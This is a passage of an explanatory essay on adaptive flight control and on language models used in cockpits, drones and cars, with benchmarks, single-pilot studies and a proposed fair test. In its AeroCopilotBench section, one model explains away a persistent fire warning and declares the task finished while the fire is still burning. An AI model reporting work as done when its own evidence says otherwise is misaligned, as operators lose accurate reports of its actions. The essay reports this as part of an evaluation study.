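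An aeroplane's response also changes with its speed, height and flap setting, and the change can be irregular, as it was in the A-7A. To train RAPTOR's equivalent for airliners, researchers would have to generate many imaginary airliners that behave realistically throughout their operating range, including close to a stall. About a dozen numbers are enough to describe a quadrotor, but an airliner requires large tables of wind-tunnel and flight data, which researchers would have to vary together in physically plausible ways.

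The time needed to observe an aircraft's behavior is another obstacle. RAPTOR trained on five-second flights, which are long enough to show most of what matters about a small drone. Flight 232's phugoid took about a minute per cycle, so five seconds would cover less than a tenth of one. A longer memory might solve this, but the controller would still have to fly safely while it gathered the data.

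The controller also has to move an aircraft to learn how it responds. A small drone can usually drop a metre without harm while its controller adapts, and most of the drones in the RAPTOR tests cost $500 or less. An airliner close to the ground may not have the height to spare. An aircraft's motion also gives no warning of some limits. The A300 that crashed in New York in 2001 responded to its rudder until the loads broke off the fin. A controller could not have found that limit safely by experiment, so, like a pilot, it would have needed that information beforehand.

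A general controller for aeroplanes may still be possible. The F-15 flights demonstrated useful adaptation in a fast jet, and an adaptive inner loop could work within limits that engineers set for each type of aircraft. But success with ten quadrotors does not show that the same approach would work on airliners, which are larger and also involve different physics.

### Why adaptation is hard to approve

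With a fixed controller, engineers can choose a flight condition, calculate how much delay or extra gain the aircraft would tolerate, and check the answer in flight. An adaptive controller can behave differently in the same condition, depending on what happened earlier. The F-15's stability margins applied to the weights its controller had at the time, and further manoeuvres changed those weights. To approve an adaptive controller, a regulator needs evidence about each flight condition and about every sequence of events that could lead to a dangerous setting.

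Mathematical proofs can cover many sequences at once, but they may guarantee less than a pilot needs. A proof for the method behind the F-15's network showed that the network's errors and weights would stay within bounds. But a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly, as pilots found with the jammed tail. Agyei and Sarhadi have no formal guarantee of stability for the Generalist Controller, and they say existing methods for analysing neural controllers do not readily extend to one that handles many systems.

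RAPTOR avoids part of the difficulty because its parameters are fixed, but a regulator would still have to consider how its 16 hidden numbers might change after a sensor fault, a gust or an unusual command. Its designers did not choose what any of those numbers represent, and the probe identified only one quantity in them.

Testing alone cannot fill the gap. The target for a hazardous failure of MCAS on the 737 MAX was one in ten million, and such targets usually apply to each hour of flight. Showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million flight hours without such a failure, or more than 3,400 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Any significant change to the software could mean starting again. Engineers therefore have to rely on analysis of how the system works, which is hardest when the system changes its own behaviour.

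Faulty measurements are a particular problem for an adaptive controller because it can respond as if the aircraft had changed. Electrical noise lowered the X-15's gain although the aircraft had not changed, and delayed velocity readings made RAPTOR's drones bob up and down. A fixed controller also responds wrongly to bad data, but it usually returns to normal when the data do, whereas an adaptive controller may have changed its settings by then.

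NASA's engineers dealt with this on the F-15 by limiting the size of the network's weights, making it ignore small errors, and running it on a separate computer whose commands had to pass through safety monitors. Restrictions like these make an adaptive controller easier to approve because they limit the harm it can do, but they also limit how large a change in the aircraft it can adapt to.

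## Language models in the cockpit

Pilots must know some things about a new aircraft that its motion doesn't reveal. RAPTOR can estimate a drone's power from its acceleration, but a controller can't tell from an aeroplane's motion which switches cut the current to a burning wire. Pilots learn this from handbooks and from their knowledge of engines, electricity and other aircraft. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text covering all these subjects, then connect the models to software tools that let them act. In an unfamiliar cockpit, such a model might supply the general knowledge that earlier automation lacked.

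### Seventy-three emergencies

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models available by early September 2026 on emergencies in two light aircraft. The Cessna 172S has one engine and fixed landing gear. The Piper PA-44 has two engines, retractable gear, and propellers that the pilot can feather, or turn edge-on to the air, to reduce drag after an engine fails. The model works the switches and watches the instruments while an imaginary captain flies. The test therefore leaves out hand control, which the tracking experiments measured in people.

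The simulated cockpit has settings and readings but does not simulate flight. The model has up to 48 turns, in which it can read an instrument, change a control, look up weather or regulations, and declare the job finished. It cannot directly see or set some facts, such as whether a fire is burning. These facts change only when the model has taken the right steps.

Each task has a list of goals for the final state of the cockpit, some of them critical, such as getting the engine running again. The 73 tasks also have 259 safety rules in total. Some rules forbid an action under certain conditions, such as opening the cabin vents during a fire. Others forbid an action altogether, such as feathering the propeller of the working engine, and others require an early step, such as setting the best gliding speed after an engine failure. A run succeeds only if the model meets every goal and never breaks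 a rule. Putting a switch back does not cancel a violation, and the software doesn't warn the model that it has broken a rule.

A second measure gives partial credit. It is the fraction of all goals met, or zero if the model misses any critical goal. A model that meets nine of ten goals, including all the critical ones, scores 0.9 on this measure but still fails the run.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks completed in all three runs | Runs without a safety violation | Average partial credit |
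|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% | 0.83 |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (lowest of the 12) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% | 0.49 |

Two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs met all the critical goals and missed something else. Only 20 met every goal but broke a safety rule. A captain might not mind some of the omissions, so the success rates probably understate how useful the models would be, though a single forgotten switch can also ruin everything that follows.

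### A fire that kept burning

One of the Cessna tasks begins with an electrical fire. The handbook procedure is to switch off the standby battery and the main power, close the vents, turn off the cabin heat and air, use the extinguisher, and switch off the remaining electrical equipment. The pilot should open the vents to clear the smoke only when the fire is out, and then restore electrical power if the flight needs it to reach an airport.

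The model deepseek-v4-pro did nearly all of this in one run, but left the standby battery armed because it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". In the simulation, that alone kept the fire burning. The model checked the warning panel five more times, and it still showed an electrical fire each time. The model reasoned that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things", then opened the vents, restored the main power and both sets of avionics (the radios and navigation equipment), and declared the job finished while the warning was still on.

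The simulated fire follows rules that Yuan and colleagues derived from the handbook, so it goes out only after the full procedure. A real fire might have gone out with the standby battery armed, or kept burning after every step. The first mistake therefore counts as a mistake partly because of the simulation's rules. Explaining away a fire warning and then letting in fresh air would be dangerous in any aircraft.

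The electrical fire was one of the hardest emergencies for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs, deepseek-v4-pro in four and GLM-5.1 in one. The other nine models never succeeded.

### Good reasons that were wrong for the aircraft

Yuan and colleagues read the written reasoning from all 557 failed runs of four models. In 39 per cent of these runs, the model gave a reason for acting against the handbook. Five such reasons came up in at least three of the four models.

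| Emergency | What models did | Their reason | Handbook procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna, electrical fire | Opened the vents during the fire | To clear the smoke | Keep them closed until the fire is out |
| Cessna, after the fire | Left some equipment off | Safer after an electrical fire | Switch it back on if the flight needs power |
| Cessna, excessive voltage | Left the first avionics switch on | The crew needs radios and navigation | Switch it off to reduce the electrical load |
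| Piper, engine fire | Closed the cowl flap, which controls cooling air to the engine | To starve the fire of air | Open it |
| Piper, propeller turning too fast | Shut the engine down | The speed control has failed | Keep it running with less throttle |

Someone with general knowledge of aircraft might well agree with several of these reasons. The errors resemble negative transfer in pilots. A model with no information about how to handle an engine fire would at least have some reason to be cautious.

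The five reasons affected four kinds of emergency in which the handbook departs from common sense. These account for 20 of the 73 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs on the affected tasks and 80 per cent of its runs on 20 control tasks, while the four weakest models averaged about 5 per cent on both groups. Across all 12 models, a 10-point increase in overall success went with an increase of about 14 points on the control tasks but only about 4 on the affected ones.

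The way Yuan and colleagues chose the affected tasks weakens the comparison. They selected them from the failures of four models, two of which were among the better ones, and tasks chosen that way tend to be hard for strong models, whatever the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the four, so its failures did not influence the choice, but nobody has shown that it failed for the same reasons.

Its results on engine fires show that success in one aircraft can be a poor guide to success in another. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all six of its runs on the Cessna but in only one of twelve on the Piper. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did worse overall, succeeded in eight of twelve on the Piper. All 12 models did better with the Cessna's engine fire than with the Piper's, but they all did better with the Piper's alternator failures than with the Cessna's voltage faults. The procedures also differ in length and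 difficulty, so these gaps do not cleanly measure how well skill transfers between aircraft.

The models were instructed to recall the handbook procedures from memory, and none of their tools could retrieve a checklist. An ATA pilot on a first flight in an unfamiliar aircraft had the cards to consult. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model could learn an unfamiliar aircraft from its manual, which is closer to what those pilots did. The aircraft may also have been familiar to the models, since both handbooks are public and could have been in the training data. No human pilots took the test, so there is no human score to compare with 72.6 per cent.

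Knowing facts about aviation was not enough for a model to handle emergencies well. Six of the models scored between 74 and 89 per cent on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about as well as deepseek-v4-pro, but succeeded in only 19 per cent of its emergency runs, compared with 46 per cent for deepseek-v4-pro.

### Steps remembered once and then forgotten

Another common failure was inconsistency, which had nothing to do with misunderstanding the aircraft. In 54 per cent of the failed runs that Yuan and colleagues read, a model left out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency, or set a control correctly and later changed it, without giving a reason. The failures of the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, included 25 records of an omitted step, and in 88 per cent of them it had performed the step in another run of the identical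 task.

GPT-5.6 Sol was much more dependable on some tasks than on others. With the same independent 72.6 per cent chance of success on every run, it would have completed about 38 per cent of the tasks three times in a row. It completed 39 tasks, or 53.4 per cent, all three times, because its failures were concentrated in the other 34, where it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs (about 41 per cent).

Three successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A model that fails one run in ten will pass three in a row 73 per cent of the time. A conventional autopilot should give the same output when an engineer repeats the same inputs from the same starting state, so the engineer can find a fault and confirm the repair. But a language model that skips a step in one test may or may not skip it in the next.

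People forget steps as well, which is why cockpits have checklists. A model given the checklist might omit far fewer, and this would be easy to test. The checklist might also help with the vents and the cowl flap, though a model that can explain away a fire warning could presumably do the same with a checklist item.

### Seconds of thought in a moving aircraft

None of these models had to hold the wings level, but in an informal trial in April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had to control a simulated Cessna. Claude wrote a program to work the controls, fixed it when it performed badly, and reached stable flight, but the aircraft then crashed while no control loop was running.

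This is only one anecdote, but it shows the difficulty of rewriting a controller in flight. Writing a controller made sense, because a short program can correct an error many times a second and Claude cannot. But it made Claude the engineer as well as the pilot, and engineers normally retune an autopilot while somebody else is flying or the aircraft is on the ground. If a simulated aircraft keeps moving while the model thinks, nothing is controlling it unless the old program keeps running until the new one is ready.

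Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, measured the delay on a real aircraft, a small indoor drone, in December 2026. Claude had to find a picture on a wall and centre it in the camera's view. Getting an image took about half a second, and estimating distances from it took another tenth. Claude then took 5.6 seconds to choose a move, and the drone took two or three more to carry it out. Claude gave commands such as "forward 50", so the drone's own electronics kept it balanced, and a separate program refused any move that would end within 35 centimetres of an obstacle.

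The crossover model gives a rough idea of how a delay of about 6.2 seconds between image and decision would limit Claude in flying by hand. Claude's crossover frequency would have to stay below 0.25 radians per second, while pilots in the tracking experiments worked at 3.25 to 4.75. Claude would have to correct errors at least thirteen times more slowly than they did. It also could not stabilise an aircraft in which an error doubled in less than about 4.3 seconds, whereas pilots coped when it doubled in 0.35 seconds.

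A six-second delay would not by itself rule out damping a motion as slow as the phugoid on Flight 232, which took about a minute per cycle, although the engines' slow effect on the flight path would use up much of the remaining margin. There is usually even more time to choose an airport or diagnose an electrical fault. A faster model could handle a wider range of motions and tasks, but delays of this length are why nearly everyone who puts a language model in charge of a vehicle puts a conventional controller underneath it.

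*PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested a related ability, predicting where an aircraft will go next. It used 708 recorded flight segments from two light aircraft, a Diamond DA40 and a Cessna 172N. In a comparison of nine set-ups, language models had average errors of 11.3 to 13.6, while the best program designed for forecasting had an error of 7.0. These errors have no stated units and are useful only for ranking. The language models were worst in the climb and on approach, where height, speed and attitude change together.

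That is weak evidence about current models, because the comparison used GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which were old by the time it appeared. A pilot also does not need to predict a row of instrument readings to fly well, since feedback corrects errors that nobody predicted. The results do support leaving the numerical work to software built for it.

### Giving orders to an autopilot

In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected language models to two open-source drone autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, through a program that checks every command before passing it on. The model decides where the drone should go, and the autopilot, already tuned to that drone, flies it there.

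In simulation, eight of eleven models completed at least 90 per cent of six short flying missions. Models from five companies then flew a mission they had not seen before on two real quadcopters, and all ten attempts succeeded. In 110 simulated trials of commands to leave the permitted area, no drone left it, partly because the checking program enforced the boundary independently of the model.

A language model can move between drones quite easily when it gives outer-loop commands. But it adapts to very little when it does, because someone has already tuned the autopilot, as in the fighter simulation.

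The models did worse on long missions. A script with no language model completed a 37.8-minute survey, but when models supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. The only record of where the mission had started, which legs remained and what counted as finished was in the model's context window, the text it can draw on. The tools' messages about a single leg read like reports on the whole mission, and the models acted on them. Ramos Silva and Burke blame part of the failure rate on their own tools. Their remedy is to have the component that tracks the mission also report its progress.

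A car test in September 2026 gives some idea of how quickly the models are changing. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench* had language models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones, while a person sat ready to brake. The model used camera images to set a direction and speed, and driver-assistance software worked the steering, accelerator and brakes. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation.

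钛媒体's *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026) describes a test in which language models drove between cones. GPT-6 Astra got 49 per cent of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 9, 10 and 45 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in AeroCopilotBench, got no further than 6 per cent. Driving between cones and putting out electrical fires are different skills, but the wide gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, is a good reason not to treat 72.6 per cent as the limit of what language models can do in a cockpit.

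The improvement between attempts is the nearest thing in these tests to a pilot getting used to an unfamiliar aircraft. GPT-6 Astra could use what had happened on its first drive without retraining. But the course stayed the same, so it may have learned the layout of the cones rather than how the car handles. Testing it with a different car on the same course, or the same car on a new course, would help separate these explanations.

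GPT-6 Astra also had no time limit. It took 5 minutes 22 seconds to cover 134.7 metres, an average of about 1.5 kilometres per hour, or roughly a third of walking pace. A car can crawl or stop while the driver thinks, but a Cessna that slowed down to wait for the model's answer would stall.

### A robot that is meant to read the manual

The plan closest to what a ferry pilot did comes from KAIST, a South Korean university. Its humanoid robot, PIBOT, is built to sit in an ordinary cockpit and work the existing controls, much as Aurora's robotic arm did in the ALIAS programme. *Toward Fully Autonomous Aviation* (Min, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which adds language models meant to take each aircraft's procedures from its manuals and to handle speech on the radio.

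David Hyunchul Shim, who leads the project, told reporters that once his team had taught the robot an aircraft's configuration, it could fly that aircraft "by simply clicking the aeroplane's type", as quoted in Futurism's *Do a Barrel Roll*. That would be useful, but the robot would be selecting prepared knowledge by name, like the network that needed a numbered tag for each system. It would be more like a pilot on a first flight if it can turn a new manual into correct procedures by itself, which no autopilot in service does. If engineers must check and correct the procedures for each type, the work looks more like filling in the KC-192's plug-in modules.

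An aircraft manual lists speeds, limits and switch positions, but seldom how far to move the stick for a given error, so PIBOT still needs an inner control loop that suits the aircraft. Its hands also add delays and slack, and problems like these were enough to upset an adaptive controller on the X-15.

In July 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Learning to Fly with ChatGPT... World's First Robot Pilot Developed* reported that Shim expected to complete the robot in 2026. The team finished its first phase and in 2024 began a second version, with a build and joints closer to a person's. By June 2026, according to KAIST's *Humanoid Robot Pilot PIBOT Wins Best Paper Award*, the robot had flown a simulator and had worked the instruments and stick while seated in a real light aircraft, a KLA-100. KAIST's account mentions no flight in a real aircraft.

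Lee (2026) reported in *Faced with shrinking population, Korea's Navy tests humanoid helmsman* that PIBOT's next public test, on 23 July 2026, was an hour as helmsman in a South Korean navy simulator of a ship's bridge. An officer gave spoken orders for a rudder angle and a heading. PIBOT repeated each order, turned the wheel, watched the ship's motion and announced when it was steady on course. The scenarios included narrow channels, bad weather and darkness.

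The same robot had now worked the controls of two very different vehicles, at least in simulators, although a large ship turns slowly enough that some delay is tolerable. KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim’s Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering* gives no figures for response time or steering accuracy, which the team still had to analyse, and no account of how much work it took to prepare the robot for the ship. The team plans to test it on a test vessel, then in daytime sailing, and finally on long voyages by day and night. On 11 October, two days before another planned demonstration, 정 (2026), in *배충식 KAIST 총장, 아이언맨 되다*, still described the robot pilot as under development.

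## The pilot as a standard for judging machines

Even if pilots took the same emergency tests as the language models, "as capable as a pilot" could still mean doing the same tasks as well, adapting as quickly to something new, or having as few accidents. A machine can match pilots in one of these and not in another. For example, NASA's thrust-control software flew an MD-11 using only its engines for control, far more accurately than pilots could, but people had to think of the method.

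The phrase also does not specify which pilot is meant. Airliners carry at least two, who check each other's work, and on Flight 232 an instructor came from the cabin to operate the throttles. A machine that replaced a crew would have to do better than one average pilot.

### Faults that never become accidents

Adaptability is an attractive standard because designers cannot list every failure in advance, as Flight 232 showed. Pilots have to cope with whatever the designers left out, and when they succeed, usually nobody investigates, so there is no record.

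Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, looked for this missing evidence for NASA. They cite a working group's figure that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. They compare the gap in the records to a problem that Abraham Wald worked on in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had bullet holes clustered in certain places, and the military planned to put armour there. Wald advised armouring the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Airline safety data have the opposite bias, because investigators study the few flights that go wrong and hardly anyone studies the rest.

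The NASA team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and 12 experienced air traffic controllers, asking for real examples of unplanned events. Pilots described comparing the time a task needed with the time they had, preparing a backup plan and deciding what would trigger it, and waiting to act until they knew more. Ten of the controllers said they adapted this way at least once every session, and a shift has several sessions. They seldom reported it, because they considered it part of the job.

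People can misremember their own performance, so the team also searched flight recordings. They trained a program on 500 approaches in which the aircraft was too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 in which it was not. In some of the normal approaches, the program identified a moment when excess speed had become likely, followed by a correction. One pilot had selected a lower speed, and another had slowed the descent. The recordings cannot show why the pilots acted, and a fast approach is much less serious than a crash. The recordings are therefore evidence that pilots make such corrections, but they do not show how many accidents the corrections prevent.

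That unknown number weakens a common argument for removing pilots. Analysts find human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents. Uber reasoned in its air taxi plans that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths. But Holbrook and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in five million airline flights. At that rate, 25 million flights would include about five fatal accidents, and eliminating human error would prevent at most four. Crews would deal with malfunctions on about five million of those 25 million flights. If automation crashed on more than four of the flights that crews now land safely, removing the pilots would make flying more dangerous.

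These figures come from different sources and most malfunctions are probably minor, so the calculation only gives a sense of scale. It does show that judging the value of pilots requires estimating the accidents they prevent as well as counting the ones they cause.

### One pilot compared with two

Experimenters can estimate what a pilot contributes by removing one from the crew. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a study, published in 2017, in which Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA did this with the FAA. Thirty-six Boeing 737-800 pilots, in 18 crews, flew from Denver to Albuquerque in a simulator with a present-day cockpit. They flew as a pair, alone, or with one pilot resting behind a device that blocked sight and sound until the other asked for help. They faced six kinds of problem, including unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak and a runaway rudder trim.

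Every pilot landed safely, even when flying alone. But during failures, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload, dropped tasks and left out steps. Pairs used checklists more accurately and held the flight path better. They also had more experience to draw on. For example, some knew to use uneven thrust to help balance the fuel, or knew of a suitable but little-used airport at Grand Junction, Colorado. Pairs made errors too, and the researchers had not finished analysing the errors when they published.

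Pilots rated normal flights with two pilots as completely or almost completely acceptable for safety, and normal flights flown alone as unacceptable. The American pilots' union ALPA cites the study as concluding that single-pilot flying poses an unacceptable risk in an emergency. That judgement rests on the pilots' ratings, since nobody crashed. Pilots know the work well, but they also have jobs at stake. The safe landings are limited evidence too, because even if all 36 pilots had flown all six problems alone, 216 safe landings could not have ruled out a crash rate of 1 per cent.

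Airbus and Dassault applied to Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, between 2019 and 2022 for approval of aircraft that one pilot could fly in the cruise while the other rested, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. EASA commissioned research on the idea. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot had to deal with either a passenger's worsening illness or the first of two hydraulic failures.

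On eight of the 18 flights, the pilot left in charge began diverting before the captain was back on duty. Four of those eight choices changed once the captain took part. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without realising that the airport was closed. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off a second warning. The pilots rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failures anywhere from almost zero to ten out of ten.

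Some crews made questionable decisions even with a second pilot. After the captain returned to the cockpit, three of the nine crews left the thrust reversers out of their landing calculation. They concluded they needed a longer runway and flew about an hour further to London, despite a warning to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had left out the reversers on purpose.

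The captains were supposed to wait 15 minutes before helping, because people think poorly just after waking. On 11 of the 18 flights, they did not fully follow this rule. Helping a busy colleague is the kind of flexibility people value in pilots. But these captains had not slept, and a captain who had just woken might have made things worse.

A second experiment for EASA used five crews to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. Four of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep while flying alone. Crews handled an engine fire about equally well whether or not the rest period had just been cut short, but with only ten pilots, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

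### What equivalent safety requires

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined both experiments with interviews, a large survey of pilots and earlier research. They compared one-pilot and two-pilot cruising in about 25 situations and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

Much of what the researchers could not replace had little to do with handling the aircraft. The second pilot checks the first one's decisions and notices if the first one falls ill. In a 1971 study, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation. Developers can use those times as a target, but no single instrument the researchers found could detect every kind of incapacitation. Simons (2025) warns that if the only pilot awake suddenly lost consciousness,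 the result might be catastrophic, because the other might not be woken in time. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake and put on a mask, and grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

The researchers reached this conclusion without showing that one-pilot cruising is less safe. They could not judge how well the planned monitoring equipment would work because the manufacturers had not given them details of it. European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in the cruise while the other flies, though the proposal would leave one pilot alone for up to two and a half hours at a time.

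EASA responded by giving priority to developing new cockpit technology for use with two pilots. The agency would consider using it to reduce the crew only if it improves safety with two pilots. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

Manufacturers argue that cockpit automation is now good enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of the cruise, with new systems and procedures to make up for the missing second pilot. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, most major aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft. Ground operators could also help. In one experiment described in NASA's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, they could assist a pilot even if they knew little about the flight beforehand,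 provided they had suitable displays.

The international pilots' federation IFALPA wants automation to add to the safety that two pilots provide, and holds that it cannot replace either pilot without compromising safety. The European research does not support so strong a claim, because the claim covers equipment that nobody has yet tested. ALPA cites emergencies such as the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, where two pilots coped after losing both engines. But famous rescues, like cases of passengers landing aircraft, are a biased sample, and they do not show what one pilot with better equipment would have done.

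The European pilots' association ECA suspects the real aim is to extend the limits on how long pilots may work. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to relax those limits, and expected no economic benefit without such a change.

### Low risk without flexibility

EASA's test is whether the whole operation is at least as safe as today's. A system that could not improvise could still pass if it prevented enough ordinary accidents to make up for the unusual ones it could not handle. That would be a good trade for passengers. Pilots also cause accidents in ways a narrower system might not. At Kegworth the crew shut down the working engine, and on Flight 587 the first officer's rudder movements broke off the fin.

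Suppose a narrow system crashes once per ten million flights in ordinary conditions, and pilots crash three times. In emergencies that the designers did not foresee, the system crashes half the time and pilots a tenth of the time. Which of them crashes less overall depends on how often such emergencies occur.

| Unforeseen emergencies per ten million flights | Crashes with the narrow system | Crashes with pilots |
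|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Pilots are safer than the narrow system only if such emergencies happen more than five times in ten million flights. The argument therefore depends largely on how often something happens that nobody planned for. Researchers cannot get that number from accident records while pilots keep resolving these events without reporting them. Collecting data on successful flights, as NASA has proposed, would help both sides, since the data could also show that pilots' rescues are rarer than pilots think.

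A system that replaces a pilot has to do better than the pilot, but an emergency system such as Garmin Autoland only has to do better than what would happen without it.

### Skill and how efficiently a system acquires it

Adaptability still matters to anyone who wants one system to fly many aircraft. It is hard to measure, because a system may fly one type well through either general ability or extensive preparation for that type. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a chosen task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. A system scores higher if the new tasks differ more from those it has met before, and lower if it needed more built-in knowledge or experience to master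 them.

An A320 autopilot holds altitude better than most people can, but it acquires no new skill when someone moves it to a DC-8, so engineers have to adapt it. The policy trained on the F-16 also did well in other simulated fighters when someone had prepared the right control settings for each. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developer. If engineers knew the aircraft and prepared the system for it, the system's success partly measures their skill.

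Two systems could both land an unfamiliar aircraft safely 95 times in 100, one after two hours of practice and the other after 10,000 simulated hours. An airline with a single type of aircraft might not care about the difference, but it would matter a great deal if the system had to take over a cockpit at once. Learning efficiency also differs from safety, since a system could learn quickly and still crash too often.

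Pilots need the same scrutiny, because a captain may do well in a familiar drill only because they have practised it, as Casner's experiment suggested. Pilots also start with years of experience of moving objects, machinery and written instructions, so "two hours of practice" understates their preparation. There is no agreed way to weigh that experience against a language model's training text or the months of simulated flying that went into training RAPTOR, but testers can at least report all of it alongside the scores.

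### A fair test

A fair comparison would put pilots and machines in an aircraft unfamiliar to all of them. It would have to be a fictional type in a simulator, because the handbooks of real aircraft may be in a language model's training data. An independent group would design the aircraft, write its manual and keep both secret. At least one procedure should contradict common practice for a sound reason, as the Piper handbook's instruction to open the cowl flap during an engine fire does.

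| Part of the test | Rule for both pilots and machines |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Fictional, with unfamiliar handling, controls and limits |
| Manual | The same text and diagrams, with the same time to study them |
| Practice | The same number of simulated flight hours |
| Failures | The same mix, in random order and without warning, with some flights having no failure |
| Outside help | None from engineers once the manual is open |

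The time limit has to apply to hours flown in the simulator, not time on the clock, because a computer could fly a thousand simulated hours overnight. If developers need to write software for the new aircraft, they should do so within the test, and the testers should report the developers' hours as part of the work of adapting. Pilots would use an ordinary cockpit and machines could receive the same measurements as data, but neither should get information that the other lacks.

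The pilots should be a random sample of working pilots, not test pilots, and some should fly in pairs. The testers should also include an autopilot tuned for the fictional type and pilots fully trained on it. Comparing the newcomers with these two groups would show how much performance each newcomer loses because the aircraft is unfamiliar.

The main score would be the share of flights that end safely without exceeding a structural limit. The second would be the time to adapt, measured from the start of a change until errors in attitude and path return to a preset level. This second score would provide the direct comparison that is missing between the Delft pilots and RAPTOR.

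The third score measures how well a pilot or machine recognises its limits. A pilot who doubts the aircraft can reach its destination may divert or ask for help, and a machine should do the same. But a machine that asked for help on every flight would be useless. The testers could stop each flight at a set point and ask for the probability of a safe landing, then square the difference between that figure and the result, counting a safe landing as 1 and a crash as 0. If the flight ended in a crash, an answer of 90 per cent would get a penalty of 0.81 and an answer of 60 per cent would get 0.36. A machine that always gave a low probability would get a large penalty on every safe flight.

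The testers should publish the three scores separately, because quick adaptation does not make up for a crash. They should also acknowledge that pilots could score better in a simulator than in a real aircraft, because they are in no real danger.

### How many flights it would take

If a system has a probability p of failing on each flight, the chance that it completes n independent flights without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still allow a perfect record 5 per cent of the time is the upper end of the plausible range, at 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

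p ≈ 3/n

Thirty safe flights in a row are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to below 1 per cent takes about 300 safe flights, and a single failure sharply raises the number of flights needed.

| Failures during the test | Flights needed to show a rate below 1% | Flights needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
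| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

Comparing two groups takes even more flights. If pilots landed safely 95 per cent of the time and a machine 90 per cent, a test would need about 435 flights by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The NASA study had 36 pilots and the A350 study had 18.

A 1 per cent failure rate would be appalling for whole flights but could be acceptable within a rare emergency. If a failure occurs once in a million flights and the system mhandles it wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the result is one crash in 100 million flights. Testing emergencies directly therefore takes far fewer trials than waiting for accidents, since it would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to demonstrate the current airline rate. This method works only for failures whose frequency someone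 can estimate, so it leaves out the unforeseen ones that make adaptability valuable.

The flights also have to be independent. Ten pilots flying 30 emergencies each would provide less information than 300 pilots flying one each, because a weak pilot may fail repeatedly for the same reason. Running identical software 300 times from the same starting point could amount to a single trial.

Three hundred safe flights in one fictional type of aircraft would be little evidence that a system could fly the next type. To measure generality, the testers have to count types as well as flights. A system that succeeded on all of ten randomly chosen types could still fail on up to 26 per cent of the others. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent would take about 300 types, twice as many as the Air Transport Auxiliary delivered during the war.
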